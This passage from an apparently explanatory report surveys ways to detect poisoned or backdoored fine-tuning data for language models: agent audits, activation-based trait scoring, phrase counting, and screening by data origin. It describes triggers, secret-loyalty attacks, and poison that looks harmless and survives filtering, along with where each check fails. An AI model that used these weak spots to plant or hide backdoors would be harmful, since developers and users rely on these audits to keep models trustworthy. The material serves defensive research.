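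False alarms are less of a burden here than in row-by-row monitoring, because the agent makes one decision about a whole dataset. A developer that audited 50 datasets a year with a 1% false-alarm rate would investigate a false alarm about once every two years. An audit with the simpler tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Repeating the audit ten times more than doubled the detection rate, and a developer can afford to do that at those prices.

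Egler and colleagues worry that an attacker could write rows meant to mislead the agent. Their attempts to distract the agent failed, but they don't rule out that a more skilled attacker would succeed. They did not test anything as rare as 32 rows in 33,000.

### Screening data by a model's activations

A developer can also run training data through a model and measure the model's internal activity, instead of relying on what it writes about the data. This resembles the probes for triggers, but it examines training rows before the model has learned from them. Each row gets a score for each trait, such as sycophancy, based on how far the model's activity lies along that trait's direction.

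*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tried this with eight traits on Qwen3.6-27B. It compared two datasets that taught the same false facts in different ways. The model that wrote one of them was told to assert each claim and never qualify it, and training on that dataset caused misalignment. The directions for all eight traits had worked perfectly on separate test text, but only the sycophancy direction distinguished the two datasets for every fact.

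Even that result is hard to interpret, because an instruction never to qualify a claim already produces compliant-sounding text. The score may have reflected the style of the data rather than the harm it would cause. *Knowingly Wrong* also points out that the method covers only traits chosen in advance. It can't flag a dataset that will fail in an unexpected way, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

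The comparison could also miss a rare trigger because it used averages. Suppose the 32 poisoned rows score 5 standard deviations above the clean ones on some trait, a very strong signal. The average over all 33,000 rows would rise by only 0.0048 standard deviations. Random variation between datasets of this size is about 0.0055, so the change would be too small to distinguish from chance.

Scoring rows one at a time would work much better. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off at 3 standard deviations flags about 31 of the poisoned rows and 45 of the clean ones. If the poisoned rows are only 2 standard deviations above the rest, the same cut-off catches about 5 of them, with the same 45 false alarms. Real scores probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, which would add false alarms.

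### Which review catches which poison

Openly harmful rows are the easiest to catch. If a model screens the whole dataset and a person reads the rows it flags, they would probably find an attack like the secret loyalty even with only a few dozen poisoned rows, as long as the dataset isn't supposed to contain similar material. Reading a random sample is a reasonable substitute only when the dataset is small or the sample covers a substantial share of it.

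If the trigger is an odd string, counting may work better than reading. A program can list every phrase that occurs in about ten or more rows and check whether those rows have something else in common. In the classifier example, all 32 rows with the trigger have the label "harmless". If half of all rows have that label, the chance that 32 rows containing an unrelated phrase would all have it is about one in four billion. Many ordinary phrases are connected to the label for good reasons, so someone would still have to read the list, but a meaningless string would stand out.

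Counting is less helpful when the trigger is a name or a topic. The program might find that users called Michael get German answers, but only if somebody thought to compare the language of the answers. SFT answers can differ in more ways than a reviewer can list in advance. An agent that reads the dataset and tests its guesses on the trained model has a better chance of finding the trigger, because it does not need a fixed list.

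Data that looks harmless row by row is the hardest to catch. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data survived strong filtering, although a model judge and a check for unusual word counts stopped more standard attacks. Egler and colleagues' agent had its lowest detection rate on number sequences from a misaligned model. When it did flag them, it was often because it read the wording of the prompts as an attempt to get around a model's safeguards, so these detections were partly luck.

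More reading would not help much with such data. The developer has to know which person or model produced the rows, and has to test a model trained on the complete mixture, since some backdoors appear only when the rows are mixed with clean data. AuditBench suggests that an auditor who tests a model without any clue from the data will often find nothing, so a suspicious origin may be the only lead.
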